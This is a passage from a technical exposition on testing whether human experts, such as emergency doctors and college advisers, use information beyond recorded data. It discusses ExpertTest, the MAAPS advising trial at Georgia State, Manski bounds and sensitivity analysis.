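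Exact cancellation would be very unlikely in a model drawn at random, but advisers do not choose students at random. A college that wants struggling students to catch up may keep directing help to them until they do about as well as everyone else. As those students catch up, the college's records come closer to exact cancellation.

### Near-cancellation and sample size

If the 0.475 in the example were raised to 0.5, the model would become faithful, and the rates would be 54 per cent with the action and 52 per cent without it. In a sample of 1,000 students, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would detect it about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 20,000 students. If the figure were 0.4775 instead, the difference would shrink to a fifth of a point, and the same detection rate would take nearly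 two million students. The benefit of the action hardly changes across these values, and for students with a job it never falls below 27.5 points.

A test is pointwise consistent if its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows, for each possible distribution separately. It is uniformly consistent if the worst chance of error across all the distributions goes to zero, leaving out effects smaller than a chosen size. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, explain that only uniform consistency lets a researcher limit the worst-case error with a finite sample. They also report a proof by Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, that under the Markov condition and faithfulness, uniformly consistent causal inference is impossible if the time order is unknown or there may be hidden common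 causes. This result applies to the adviser because U is a hidden common cause, even though the adviser's action clearly comes before the student's results.

Zhang and Spirtes propose stronger versions of faithfulness for linear models with Gaussian noise. One of them, λ-strong-faithfulness, requires every partial correlation to exceed a fixed number λ unless the graph forces it to be zero. The other, the k-constraint, requires the partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect between them, so that a small correlation implies a small effect. They suggest that social scientists who interpret regression coefficients causally and drop the insignificant variables are implicitly assuming something like this. That habit would mislead the college in the example with 54 and 52 per cent, because the correlation between action and outcome is only 0.02, while acting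 improves the chances of a student with a job by 30 points.

Weaker assumptions do not help with this graph. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, looked for one that still permits uniformly consistent estimates. As *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) describes it, their assumption limits only how small the correlation between two variables in a triangle can be, relative to the strength of the arrow that joins them. U, A and Y form a triangle, so the assumption assumes away the near-cancellation that would hide a good adviser. Whether the strong versions usually hold is a separate question, which *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) describes as vital for learning causal structure from data.

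The points above concern tests that find no dependence. A test that finds dependence supports the conclusion of Proposition 3.3 whether or not the model is faithful.

### How ExpertTest works

To test for dependence given X, an analyst has to compare cases with the same features, and in most datasets few cases match exactly. Alur and colleagues designed a procedure called ExpertTest that compares similar cases in pairs. They wrote it for forecasts, though the same steps can test actions:

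1. Find the two cases with the most similar features and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are L pairs.
2. Compute the loss of the real data, for example the number of cases in which the forecast and the outcome differ.
3. Toss a fair coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two forecasts. Leave the features and outcomes where they are, and recompute the loss.
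4. Repeat the third step to produce K artificial datasets.
5. Calculate τ, the share of artificial datasets whose loss is lower than that of the real data, with a coin toss to settle each tie.

If forecasts and outcomes are independent given X, and both members of a pair have the same features, then swapping their forecasts produces an equally likely dataset. The loss on the real dataset is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 datasets. A very small τ means that the real forecasts fit the outcomes better than almost all of the rearranged ones, which would be unlikely under independence. This reasoning requires no model of how the expert makes forecasts.

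Here are four pairs of students with identical records. An adviser has forecast a good term (1) or a bad one (0) for each.

| Pair | First student: forecast, outcome | Second student: forecast, outcome | Errors as recorded | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The real data contain one error. Four coin tosses give 16 equally likely patterns of swaps. A swap in the fourth pair changes nothing, because both forecasts are the same. Two of the 16 patterns leave the first three pairs alone, so they also give one error, while the other 14 give three, five or seven errors. With many artificial datasets, about an eighth tie with the real data, and breaking the ties by coin toss counts about half of them against the adviser. So τ is about 1/16, or 0.06. If the adviser had got the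 third pair the wrong way round, the real data would contain three errors and τ would be about 0.31.

With yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes, only pairs that differ in both are informative. The test in effect calculates the probability that a fair coin would favour the expert in at least as many of these pairs. Alur and colleagues show that swapping the forecasts in an informative pair either creates one false alarm and one miss or removes one of each, so the results stay the same even if the loss function weights one kind of error far more heavily than the other.

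The rule for ties is too lenient when there are few informative pairs. With three informative pairs, an adviser who guesses will get all of them right one time in eight, but τ is about 1/16. Putting all the tied datasets in a single random order, instead of tossing a separate coin for each comparison, would correct this.

ExpertTest can also miss dependence even in a large sample. Suppose an action is associated with good outcomes among first-year students and equally strongly with bad outcomes among older ones. A and Y are then dependent given X, but the swaps that raise the loss in one group offset those that lower it in the other. When the test is applied to actions, good targeting can also produce a negative association, so the version that Schechtman and colleagues adapted for advisers checks both directions.

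### The price of imperfect matches

Alur and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of a false alarm. If forecasts and outcomes are independent given X, then for any threshold α,

P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1).

The last term reflects the limited number of artificial datasets and is about 0.001 when K = 1,000. The middle term accounts for imperfect matches. Given the two forecasts in a pair, there is a true probability that they would have been swapped, and ε is the largest gap between this probability and 1/2 in any pair. When every pair matches exactly, ε is zero and the middle term disappears.

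Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose an adviser would forecast a good term with probability 0.501 for the first student in each pair and 0.5 for the second. Then ε is 0.001, and with 100 pairs the middle term is 0.095. A test at the 5 per cent level could therefore raise a false alarm almost 15 per cent of the time. This is an upper limit and the true rate may be much lower, but poor matching did cause false alarms in a simulation by Alur and colleagues. They generated 500 cases with three features, and both the forecast and the outcome were the sum of those features plus separate noise. No private information was involved, so the test should have rejected independence about 5 per cent of the time. When they paired off all 500 cases, it rejected every time. Within a poorly matched pair, the case with the larger features tends to have both the higher forecast and the higher outcome,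 and the test cannot distinguish this pattern from the effect of private information.

Using fewer pairs gives closer matches but reduces power. In another simulation with 600 cases, the features were useless and the expert ordered the forecasts correctly in 70 per cent of pairs. The test detected this expert about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80 per cent of the time with 40. The trade-off gets harder as the number of features grows. Alur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches α in large samples if the expert treats similar cases similarly and the number of pairs grows more slowly than the d-th root of the number of cases, where d is the number of features. With nine features and 3,617 cases, that root is about 2.5. The theorem does not prescribe a number of pairs for a given sample, but it provides little assurance when there are many features and no exact matches.

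ExpertTest scales poorly to many features, and other tests may then have more power. Every alternative still requires assumptions, because Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that testing conditional independence is impossible in full generality.

The test also loses power when the action is rare or the good outcome is very common, because few pairs then differ in both action and outcome, and only those pairs are informative. If the action and the outcome are roughly unrelated, a pair differs in both with probability 2a(1 − a) · 2q(1 − q), where a is the share of cases with the action and q is the share with a good outcome. When both shares are one half, about 200 of 800 pairs are informative. When advisers act on 2 per cent of students and 90 per cent of students do well, only about six of the 800 are informative.

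This makes it hard to test for the kind of expertise that makes human discretion attractive. A student's trouble with walking matters to an adviser partly because it is unusual, and the right response may be one that hardly any other student needs. Advisers at Georgia State University logged advice to seek disability services only twice, and Schechtman and colleagues had no informative pair to test it with.

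### Emergency doctors and gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to the 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding described earlier, seen at three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how likely such a patient is to need treatment. They are blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a history of fainting with the bleeding. The score runs from 0 to 23, and according to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. It leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about.

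Admission counts as a forecast of an adverse outcome. The researchers recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding while in hospital, died within 30 days, or went home and was then admitted with bleeding within 30 days. A purely diagnostic endoscopy did not count. About 42 per cent of patients had an adverse outcome.

Judged by accuracy alone, the doctors did no better than the score. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, including 99 per cent of those with an adverse outcome, and their decisions matched the outcome in 55 per cent of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have matched the outcome in 60 per cent of cases and included 98 per cent of the patients with an adverse outcome. A threshold of 7 would have raised the accuracy to 79 per cent but included only 73 per cent of those patients.

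ExpertTest asks whether the doctors could tell apart patients whose nine inputs were the same. With 1,000 artificial datasets, the results were:

| Pairs | Exact matches | Informative pairs | Informative pairs the doctors got right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
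| 1,808 | 1,543 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

In the fourth row, 956 of the 1,000 pairs are uninformative because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors admitted the patient who had an adverse outcome and sent home the one who did not. Flipping a fair coin would do that well less than once in ten billion attempts. The lenient rule for ties matters only in the first row, where the chance of getting at least five of six pairs right is 0.11, not 0.061. All the pairs in the first four rows match exactly, so imperfect matching cannot explain the result.

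The matches are exact only because the score sorts its four numerical inputs into a few bands. Two patients in the same band can have different haemoglobin levels, and a doctor may have read the exact levels in the laboratory report. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the unrounded values. No two patients then matched exactly, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar, and the result favoured the doctors by 36 to 6. Other entries in the hospital's files might still account for some of what the doctors knew. The study supports the conclusion that no algorithm limited to these nine inputs could capture all the information in the doctors' decisions, but it does not show that the doctors knew something missing from every record.

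### Could admission have changed the outcome?

That conclusion depends on treating admission as a forecast that does not affect what it predicts. If admission does affect the recorded outcome, Proposition 3.3 applies, and the dependence could come from the effect of admission, the doctors' information, or both.

The definition of an adverse outcome gives some reason for concern, because parts of it depend on the doctor's decision. Only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there, and only a patient who went home can return to be admitted. A patient whose bleeding would have stopped without treatment counts as a correct discharge if sent home, because they never come back. If the same patient is admitted, a specialist may find the source of the bleeding and treat it, and the patient then counts as a correct admission. Admission can also prevent deaths, which would push the association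 the other way and hide some of the doctors' skill.

The figures cannot exclude the first possibility. They imply that about 48 per cent of admitted patients had an adverse outcome, compared with about 3 per cent of those sent home. If the doctors had admitted patients at random, and admission alone had produced this gap, the informative pairs would have favoured the doctors by about 30 to 1, which is not far from the study's 42 to 2, or 21 to 1.

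Medical practice makes this explanation hard to believe. If it were true, hospitals would be performing urgent procedures on almost half of their admitted patients, nearly all of whom would have been fine at home. A specialist usually decided separately from the emergency doctor whether to perform a procedure, and had little reason to treat a patient who was not bleeding seriously. The doctors' information therefore probably accounts for much of the association, but the evidence for this comes from how hospitals work, not from the small p-value.

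## The college advising study

Advisers give advice in order to change how a student's term goes, so it cannot be treated as a forecast in the way a hospital admission can if the decision hardly changes the recorded outcome. Schechtman and colleagues nevertheless adapted ExpertTest to advisers at Georgia State University, who had logged their work in unusual detail during a randomised trial. The figures below are from the version of their paper dated 30 July 2025.

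### The trial

The trial tested a programme called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) at eleven large public universities in the United States, starting in autumn 2016. The trial's students, more than 10,000 in all, came from low-income families or were the first in their families to attend college. The research organisation Ithaka S+R assigned about half of them at random to the programme. These students got a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who reviewed their degree plans, responded to software alerts and contacted them when something seemed to be going wrong. They also kept their university's ordinary advising, which was all the control group received.

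Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues (2021) found in *MAAPS Advising Experiment* that, after four years, Georgia State students in the programme had a higher average GPA than the control group (3.10 against 2.94, p = 0.001) and had earned more credits (91.1 against 85.5, p = 0.029). Their graduation rate was 33 per cent, against 29 per cent in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant. After six years the rates were 68 and 61 per cent (p = 0.018), according to the follow-up report by Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), also called *MAAPS Advising Experiment*. Nearly all of the gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70 per cent in the programme and 55 per cent in the control group. For other students the rates were 69 and 68 per cent.

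Across all eleven universities, 70 per cent of students in each group graduated. The evaluators looked at two outcomes at each university and called a result significant if p was below 0.10, so about two of the 22 comparisons should look significant by chance. The two they found were the gain in graduation at Georgia State and a five-point fall in persistence (having graduated or still being enrolled) at the University of California, Riverside. The Georgia State result is still more credible than a chance finding, because the effect on GPA was already strong after four years and only Georgia State continued the programme for all six.

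### What the random assignment does not settle

The data that Schechtman and colleagues received cover 1,037 Georgia State students, 520 in the programme and 517 in the control group. Five advisers, never more than three at a time, logged 5,269 meetings with the students in the programme. For each meeting they ticked any of 20 kinds of intervention, such as advice to correct a schedule or to see an instructor, and sometimes added a comment.

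Students were randomly assigned to the programme, but advisers chose which of them to advise to correct their schedules, partly based on what each student told them. Comparing students in the programme with those outside it therefore estimates the effect of the whole programme. A comparison within the programme between students who did and did not get a particular piece of advice is still confounded, because U affects both the advice and the outcome, as it does in any other college's records.

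The gain in graduation doesn't show that the advisers chose well, either. The programme could produce the same gain if regular meetings helped everybody and advisers handed out specific advice by lottery. Random assignment to the programme also can't serve as an instrument for one kind of advice, because the programme changed caseloads, follow-up and many kinds of advice at once.

### Adapting the test

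Schechtman and colleagues removed students with missing data on transfer status, high-school grades or expected family contribution (an estimate of what a family can pay). This left 424 students from the programme and 3,507 meetings.

The main tests use one observation per student and semester. A is 1 if an adviser gave a certain kind of advice in at least one meeting that semester. In one set of tests, Y is 1 if the student's GPA for that semester was at least the average of 3.5. In another, Y is 1 if the student was enrolled the following term or had graduated. X consists of what the university knew when the student first enrolled, such as age, gender, high-school grades and test scores. X leaves out race and ethnicity because Georgia State's early-warning systems do not use them.

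The procedure pairs students with similar features within each semester, giving 800 pairs in total for GPA and 700 for enrolment. It then compares the real data with 1,000 artificial datasets, testing separately for a positive and a negative association between advice and outcome.

Twenty kinds of advice and two directions make 40 tests for each outcome. Without a correction, about two would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Schechtman and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the second smallest by 40/2, the third by 40/3 and so on. If an adjusted p-value exceeds one further down the list, the correction lowers it to match.

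Five kinds of advice passed:

| Advice | Outcome | Direction | Corrected p-value | Informative pairs in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review degree planner | GPA | Positive | 0.040 | 70 of 111 |
| Schedule an appointment | GPA | Negative | 0.040 | 76 of 121 |
| Correct schedule | GPA | Negative | 0.04995 | 55 of 87 |
| Progression issues | GPA | Negative | 0.04995 | 63 of 98 |
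| Recommended schedule | Enrolment | Positive | 0.040 | 24 of 32 |

We can check the p-values without artificial datasets by using the last column to calculate how often a fair coin would do at least as well. After the same correction, this gives 0.051 for the degree planner, appointments and progression issues, 0.078 for schedule corrections and 0.14 for recommended schedules, all above 0.05. The published values are lower because the rule for ties favours the adviser and because 1,000 random datasets give only a rough estimate of such small probabilities. The difference between 0.040 and 0.051 hardly matters, but the evidence on enrolment is much weaker than the published values suggest.

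Schechtman and colleagues also tested whether advice in the first year was associated with persistence or graduation after four years. No result was significant, and the lowest corrected p-value was 0.24. They suspect that three years is too long for early advice to leave a detectable trace. These tests also had only 100 pairs. About a third of students graduate within four years, so even if half of all students received a given kind of advice, only about 22 pairs would be informative about graduation. By the coin calculation, 19 of those 22 would have to point the same way for that one kind of advice to pass.

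### What the software could have known

Georgia State's alert software predicted each student's academic risk, and advisers could see the prediction. Schechtman and colleagues did not have the past predictions or details of the model, so they tested whether the advice was associated with outcomes in ways that no algorithm limited to X could explain. The choice of X is therefore critical to the test.

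Schechtman and colleagues' X contains nothing recorded after enrolment. They had grades and credits for every term but left them out because the test is not designed for repeated measurements. Suppose two students arrive with the same grades and test scores, and by the third year one of them has failed two courses. An adviser warns that student about progression, and the student's next GPA is low. The pair counts towards a significant result, although the failed courses are in the university's records and current alert software could easily use them. A significant result could therefore occur even if advisers know nothing beyond the administrative records.

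Those records also include race. Rossman and colleagues found in the four-year data that Black students in the programme at Georgia State received more interventions than other students, averaging 47.0 against 41.4. The difference remained when they looked separately at students with higher and lower entrance-test scores. Black students in the control group were also less likely to graduate than others. Since the pairing does not account for race, this pattern could contribute to the negative associations between advice and GPA.

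Another problem is that the GPA tests compare advice with GPA from the same semester, so an adviser may hear in October about a failed exam that has already lowered the outcome. The assumed causal graph excludes this, because in it the outcome comes entirely after the action.

The semesters are not independent evidence either. X is fixed, so the same two students can form a pair in several semesters. If one of them keeps missing appointments and has lower grades throughout, that one contrast can count up to eight times. Tossing a new coin for each semester then makes the pattern look far less likely to be due to chance than it is.

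These problems would remain even if all the matches were close, and some were not. With 800 pairs, an ε of only 0.001 adds 55 percentage points to the upper limit on the false alarm rate given earlier, so the guarantee is of little use here.

### The two-thirds estimate

The five kinds of advice account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, or 67 per cent. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that these interventions were "potentially expertly targeted", and they qualify the claim with "plausibly" in their abstract. They add that a significant result is necessary for expert targeting but not sufficient.

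The estimate counts every instance of each kind of advice that passed, but dependence implies only that, for some students, the advice changed the outcome or private information changed the advice. Even in the targeting model, where the human is an expert, ten of the 50 actions fail the definition. The clearest problem is the recommended schedule, which advisers gave to most students by default. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the targeting condition trivial, but the total still includes the schedule's 1,601 instances. Without them, the share is 48 per cent.

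The estimate is not a reliable upper limit either, because the test may have had too few informative pairs to detect expert targeting in the other 15 kinds of advice. Common advice tends to produce more informative pairs, and the four most common kinds were all among the five that passed. The two-thirds figure therefore partly reflects how often advisers ticked each box.

### Do the results survive the robustness checks?

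Schechtman and colleagues repeated the tests with the students whose transfer status was unknown. They describe the results as similar, except that advice to seek departmental guidance became significant and schedule corrections lost significance. Their table shows that advice to seek academic support also became significant, and that advice about progression issues lost significance (p = 0.20), leaving three of the original five significant results.

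They also repeated the tests without the students of one adviser, who had ticked only ten of the 20 boxes even when the comments described other advice. They report that the results did not change, but the p-value for recommended schedules rose from 0.04 to 0.16, which leaves no significant result for enrolment. The GPA results in the same table match the original ones to the last digit for every kind of advice. A new run with fewer students and new random swaps would almost never produce identical numbers, so the table probably reprints the original GPA results.

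Some of the results depend on the cut-off for a good GPA. Of the six cut-offs, which range from 2.75 to 4.0, the degree planner passes only at 3.5. Advice about progression issues passes at every cut-off up to 3.75. Advice to schedule an appointment passes at all six and remains significant with the additional students, so its negative association with GPA is the study's most stable finding.

### The advisers' comments

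Schechtman and colleagues searched the advisers' comments for evidence of why the advisers acted. They first sorted 1,594 comments by theme. Schechtman then read the comments on meetings that included kinds of advice with a significant result, and noted a reason only where an adviser had clearly stated one. For comparison, the same coding covered three common kinds of advice without a significant result.

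| Advice | Passed the test | Meetings | Comments with a reason | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct schedule | Yes | 756 | 36 | Course load (18) |
| Progression issues | Yes | 972 | 27 | Degree progress, choice of major (8 each) |
| Schedule an appointment | Yes | 1,343 | 157 | Low engagement (109) |
| Recommended schedule | Yes | 1,915 | 243 | Student's request (243) |
| Develop or review degree planner | Yes | 2,384 | 6 | Course problem, degree progress (2 each) |
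| Adjust course balance | No | 241 | 14 | Course problem (6) |
| Financial issues | No | 626 | 65 | Financial block on registration (52) |
| Non-financial requirements | No | 348 | 3 | Other block on registration (3) |

Some comments describe facts about students that rarely reach a database. One student had no permanent home, and another was at college mainly because of pressure from a father. Advisers also responded differently to similar wishes. One adviser let a student drop a mathematics course and take it in the summer, because the student felt unready and had handled summer courses before. When another student wanted a break from mathematics, the adviser pressed for the course anyway to keep the degree on track. Schechtman and colleagues argue that such judgement would be hard to replace by adding a few fields to the data, because the reasons vary so much.

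The comments suggest why appointments were negatively associated with GPA. Advisers mostly contacted students who had missed a meeting or never booked one, and these students may well have been heading for lower grades already. This supports the idea that advisers were reaching out to students at risk, and makes it less likely that the advice itself lowered grades. However, noticing a missed appointment takes little expertise, and software could do it from a calendar. The low grades would also follow if the reminders had no effect.

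The only reason stated in the comments on recommended schedules was that the student had asked, which suggests nuisance confounding. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this and looked instead for schedules that advisers had adapted to a student. They found 81 instances, which they consider a large undercount because their coding rule was strict. These are evidence that private information shaped what the schedules contained. But A records only whether an adviser recommended a schedule, so the test cannot distinguish an adapted schedule from a standard one.

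The comparison with other advice gives limited support. Schechtman and colleagues stress that financial blocks on registration, the main reason for financial advice, might be predictable from administrative data. Only three comments give a reason for advice on non-financial requirements. Advice to adjust course balance doesn't fit the pattern. Advisers gave much the same reasons for it as for schedule corrections and progression warnings, but it did not pass the test. Schechtman and colleagues suspect inconsistent labelling, since three quarters of the meetings with this advice also had one of the other two boxes ticked. Financial advice is therefore the only substantial contrast.

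Many decisions have no written explanation. The degree planner contributes more to the two-thirds estimate than any other kind of advice, but only six comments from 2,384 meetings give a reason for that advice. Advisers chose when to write comments, and they may have written more often about unusual cases.

Even a complete set of reasons would mainly help us assess the targeting condition. To compare e(1) with e(0), we would also need to know how often advisers learned the same fact about a student and did not act on it. Effectiveness and heterogeneity depend on what would have happened under different advice, which we cannot learn from stated reasons. The adviser who insisted on mathematics knew that the student wanted a break and had a sensible reason to overrule that wish. The student agreed to take the course, and we do not know whether a term without it would have turned out better.

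## How far the data narrow the answer

The table of actions and outcomes limits how much better or worse advisers could do than a simple rule, but it cannot show whether they do better. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range without fixing its value. The range is sharp if models that fit the data can put the quantity as close as we like to either end. A larger sample makes estimates of the ends more precise but doesn't move the ends closer together.

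### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose a university wants to know how many students would do well if advisers always acted. We can split this probability into two parts:

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0) · P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0)

The records contain everything on the right except the last probability, the share of students who got no help but would have done well with it. That probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Manski (1990) introduced bounds of this kind in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that they require no assumption about how people came to receive the treatment.

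In the familiar table, P(A = 1, Y = 1) = 0.36, P(A = 1, Y = 0) = 0.14, P(A = 0, Y = 1) = 0.28 and P(A = 0, Y = 0) = 0.22. For every 100 cases, we first count all the missing outcomes as bad and then count them all as good:

| Policy | Good outcomes in the records | Missing outcomes | Fewest good outcomes | Most good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 36 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| Never act | 28 | 50 | 28 | 78 |

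The average effect of acting is therefore between 0.36 − 0.78 = −0.42 and 0.86 − 0.28 = 0.58. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) gives the lower bound as −P(A = 1, Y = 0) − P(A = 0, Y = 1) and the upper bound as P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0, Y = 0). These four probabilities add up to one, so the range always has a width of one. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range. But any range of width one between −1 and 1 contains zero, so these bounds never show whether the action helps on average.

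### The range for the human's advantage

The records contain the human's own average result. Among cases with the same features, the best rule is either always to act or never to act, and only the results of these two rules are uncertain.

If all the missing outcomes are good, always acting does better than the human by P(A = 0, Y = 0), because it rescues every case that the human left alone and that ended badly. Never acting does better by P(A = 1, Y = 0). If all the missing outcomes are bad, always acting does worse than the human by P(A = 0, Y = 1), and never acting does worse by P(A = 1, Y = 1). The human's advantage over the better of these two rules is therefore between

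−max(P(A = 0, Y = 0), P(A = 1, Y = 0)) and min(P(A = 0, Y = 1), P(A = 1, Y = 1)),

where every probability is conditional on X = x. The range is sharp because the outcomes missing for one rule belong to different cases from those missing for the other, so we can fill them in separately. If X takes several values, we average each end over them.

For the table, the human's advantage over the best rule is between −0.22 and +0.28. The range includes zero for every possible table, so no table can prove that a human does better than the best rule.

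A table can still rule out an advantage. If good outcomes never occur without the action, the upper end of the range is zero. In the scholarship example, where nobody wins without a nomination, the range is −0.25 to 0. The lower end is zero only if every case ends well.

Recording more features can also reduce the possible advantage. Suppose the 100 cases fall into two groups that the algorithm can distinguish:

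| | Action, good | Action, bad | No action, good | No action, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Second group | 6 | 9 | 23 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, but a rule that acts only in the first group now has at least 30 + 23 = 53 good outcomes, compared with the human's 64, so the human's advantage is at most 0.11 instead of 0.28. The rule agrees with the human in most cases, and wherever they agree, the records contain the rule's outcome. If the human's choice depended entirely on the features, some rule would match it in every case, and the upper bound on the advantage would be zero.

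The targeting gain has a range too. A lottery that acts in half of all cases would achieve between 0.32 and 0.82, so the gain is between −0.18 and +0.32. The width of this range is 2 · P(A = 1) · P(A = 0), which is at most one half, but the range always contains zero.

### Assumptions about how people decide

Narrower ranges require assumptions, and in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski stresses the tension between strong assumptions and credible conclusions. Tabarrok's *Manski Bounds* (2008) works through Manski and Nagin's study of juvenile offenders, which shows how much the conclusions can depend on the assumptions chosen.

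The data cover 13,197 juveniles in Utah from 1970 to 1974. Judges sentenced 11 per cent of them to residential treatment. Of these, 77 per cent reoffended within two years, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Manski and Nagin considered two assumptions about the judges. Under the first, judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. Under the second, called skimming, they send the worst offenders to residential treatment whether or not it helps. The effect of residential treatment on the probability of reoffending then has these ranges:

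| Earlier referrals | No assumption | Judges minimise reoffending | Skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.48 to 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.65 to 0.07 |
| 2 or more | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.13 | −0.65 to 0.02 |

If the judges are good at minimising reoffending, residential treatment can lower it by at most a few percentage points on average. If they skim, treatment might lower it by 65 points and can raise it by at most 9. Manski and Nagin then also assumed that the effect of treatment does not depend on the judicial district. With that assumption, the model in which judges minimise reoffending implied that treatment raises it in all three groups, while the skimming model implied that treatment lowers it in two of them. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions about the judges than on the data.

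The same two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the human in the table of 100 cases. Suppose first that the human chooses well, meaning that cases with the action and cases without it each do at least as well on average as they would have under the opposite choice. Then neither rule can achieve more than 0.64, and the human's advantage is between 0 and 0.28. Judging the human this way is circular, because it assumes that the choices are good.

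Suppose instead that the human directs help to students who would do worse than the rest with or without it. Of the students who got help, 72 per cent did well, so at least 72 per cent of the others would also have done well with it. Always acting would then achieve at least 0.72, and the human's advantage would be between −0.22 and −0.08. An adviser might well describe the job as helping those at greatest risk and not realise that, in this table, this implies always acting would do better. The targeting model violates the assumption, because the students its adviser tends not to help would do worse with help than those who receive it.

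### If the action never harms

Another possible assumption is that acting never turns a good outcome into a bad one. The 28 students who did well without help would then also have done well with it, and the 14 who did badly with help would also have done badly without it. Always acting would give between 64 and 86 good outcomes, and never acting would give between 28 and 64. The human's advantage would therefore be between −0.22 and 0.

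Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) attributes it to Manski (1997) and shows that the assumption raises the lower bound on the average effect to zero.

A college could defend the assumption more easily for a reminder that students are free to ignore than for a timetable that might force them into unsuitable courses. The table cannot show whether the assumption holds, because it fits both the targeting model, in which the action harms some students, and the common-cause model, in which the action has no effect.

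Subtracting a penalty for each action makes an advantage possible again, as in the scholarship example. If the penalty is 0.2 of a good outcome, the human's net result is 0.54, always acting gives between 0.44 and 0.66, and never acting still gives between 0.28 and 0.64. The human's advantage is then between −0.12 and +0.10.

### Limiting the influence of private information

Sensitivity analysis replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a number that the analyst can vary. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far private information can shift the odds of acting. Among cases with the same recorded features, it assumes that

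1/Λ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] ÷ [P(A = 1) / P(A = 0)] ≤ Λ

for every u, where e(u) is again the probability that the human acts given private information u. If Λ = 1, the human ignores private information, and there is no unmeasured confounding. In the table, the human acts in half of all cases, so the overall odds are 1. With Λ = 2, private information can move the probability of acting no lower than 1/3 and no higher than 2/3.

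By Bayes' rule, this also means that any given kind of private information can be at most Λ times as common among cases with the action as among cases without it, and vice versa. Since 28 per cent of cases with the action ended badly, between 14 and 56 per cent of the other cases would have ended badly with it if Λ = 2. Always acting would therefore lead to good outcomes in at least 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.58 of all cases and at most 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.79.

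For larger values of Λ, we also need the corresponding limit on good outcomes. With Λ = 4, the limit on bad outcomes would allow all the missing outcomes to be bad. But good outcomes must be at least a quarter as common as in the group with the action, so at least 18 per cent of the missing ones are good. The same reasoning applies to never acting:

| Λ | Probability of acting | Always act | Never act | Human's advantage |
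|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.63 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.42 to 0.67 | −0.15 to +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.825 | 0.35 to 0.725 | −0.185 to +0.19 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 0.28 to 0.78 | −0.22 to +0.28 |

The human does worse than always acting if Λ is below about 1.57, the ratio of the two groups' rates of bad outcomes (0.44/0.28). At or above that value, the action might have no effect, with private information accounting for the whole difference between the groups. The targeting model requires Λ = 4, and its true advantage of 0.04 is well inside the range for that value.

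Sensitivity analysis cannot prove that the human has an advantage, however small a Λ we assume, because every range includes the value for Λ = 1, where the human can at best tie with the better rule.

Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, report that analysts typically calibrate Λ against recorded features to justify the value they choose. For example, a college could check how much the odds of acting change when it takes students' earlier grades into account. If no recorded feature changes the odds by more than a factor of 1.3, a Λ of 1.5 might look like a cautious limit for private information.

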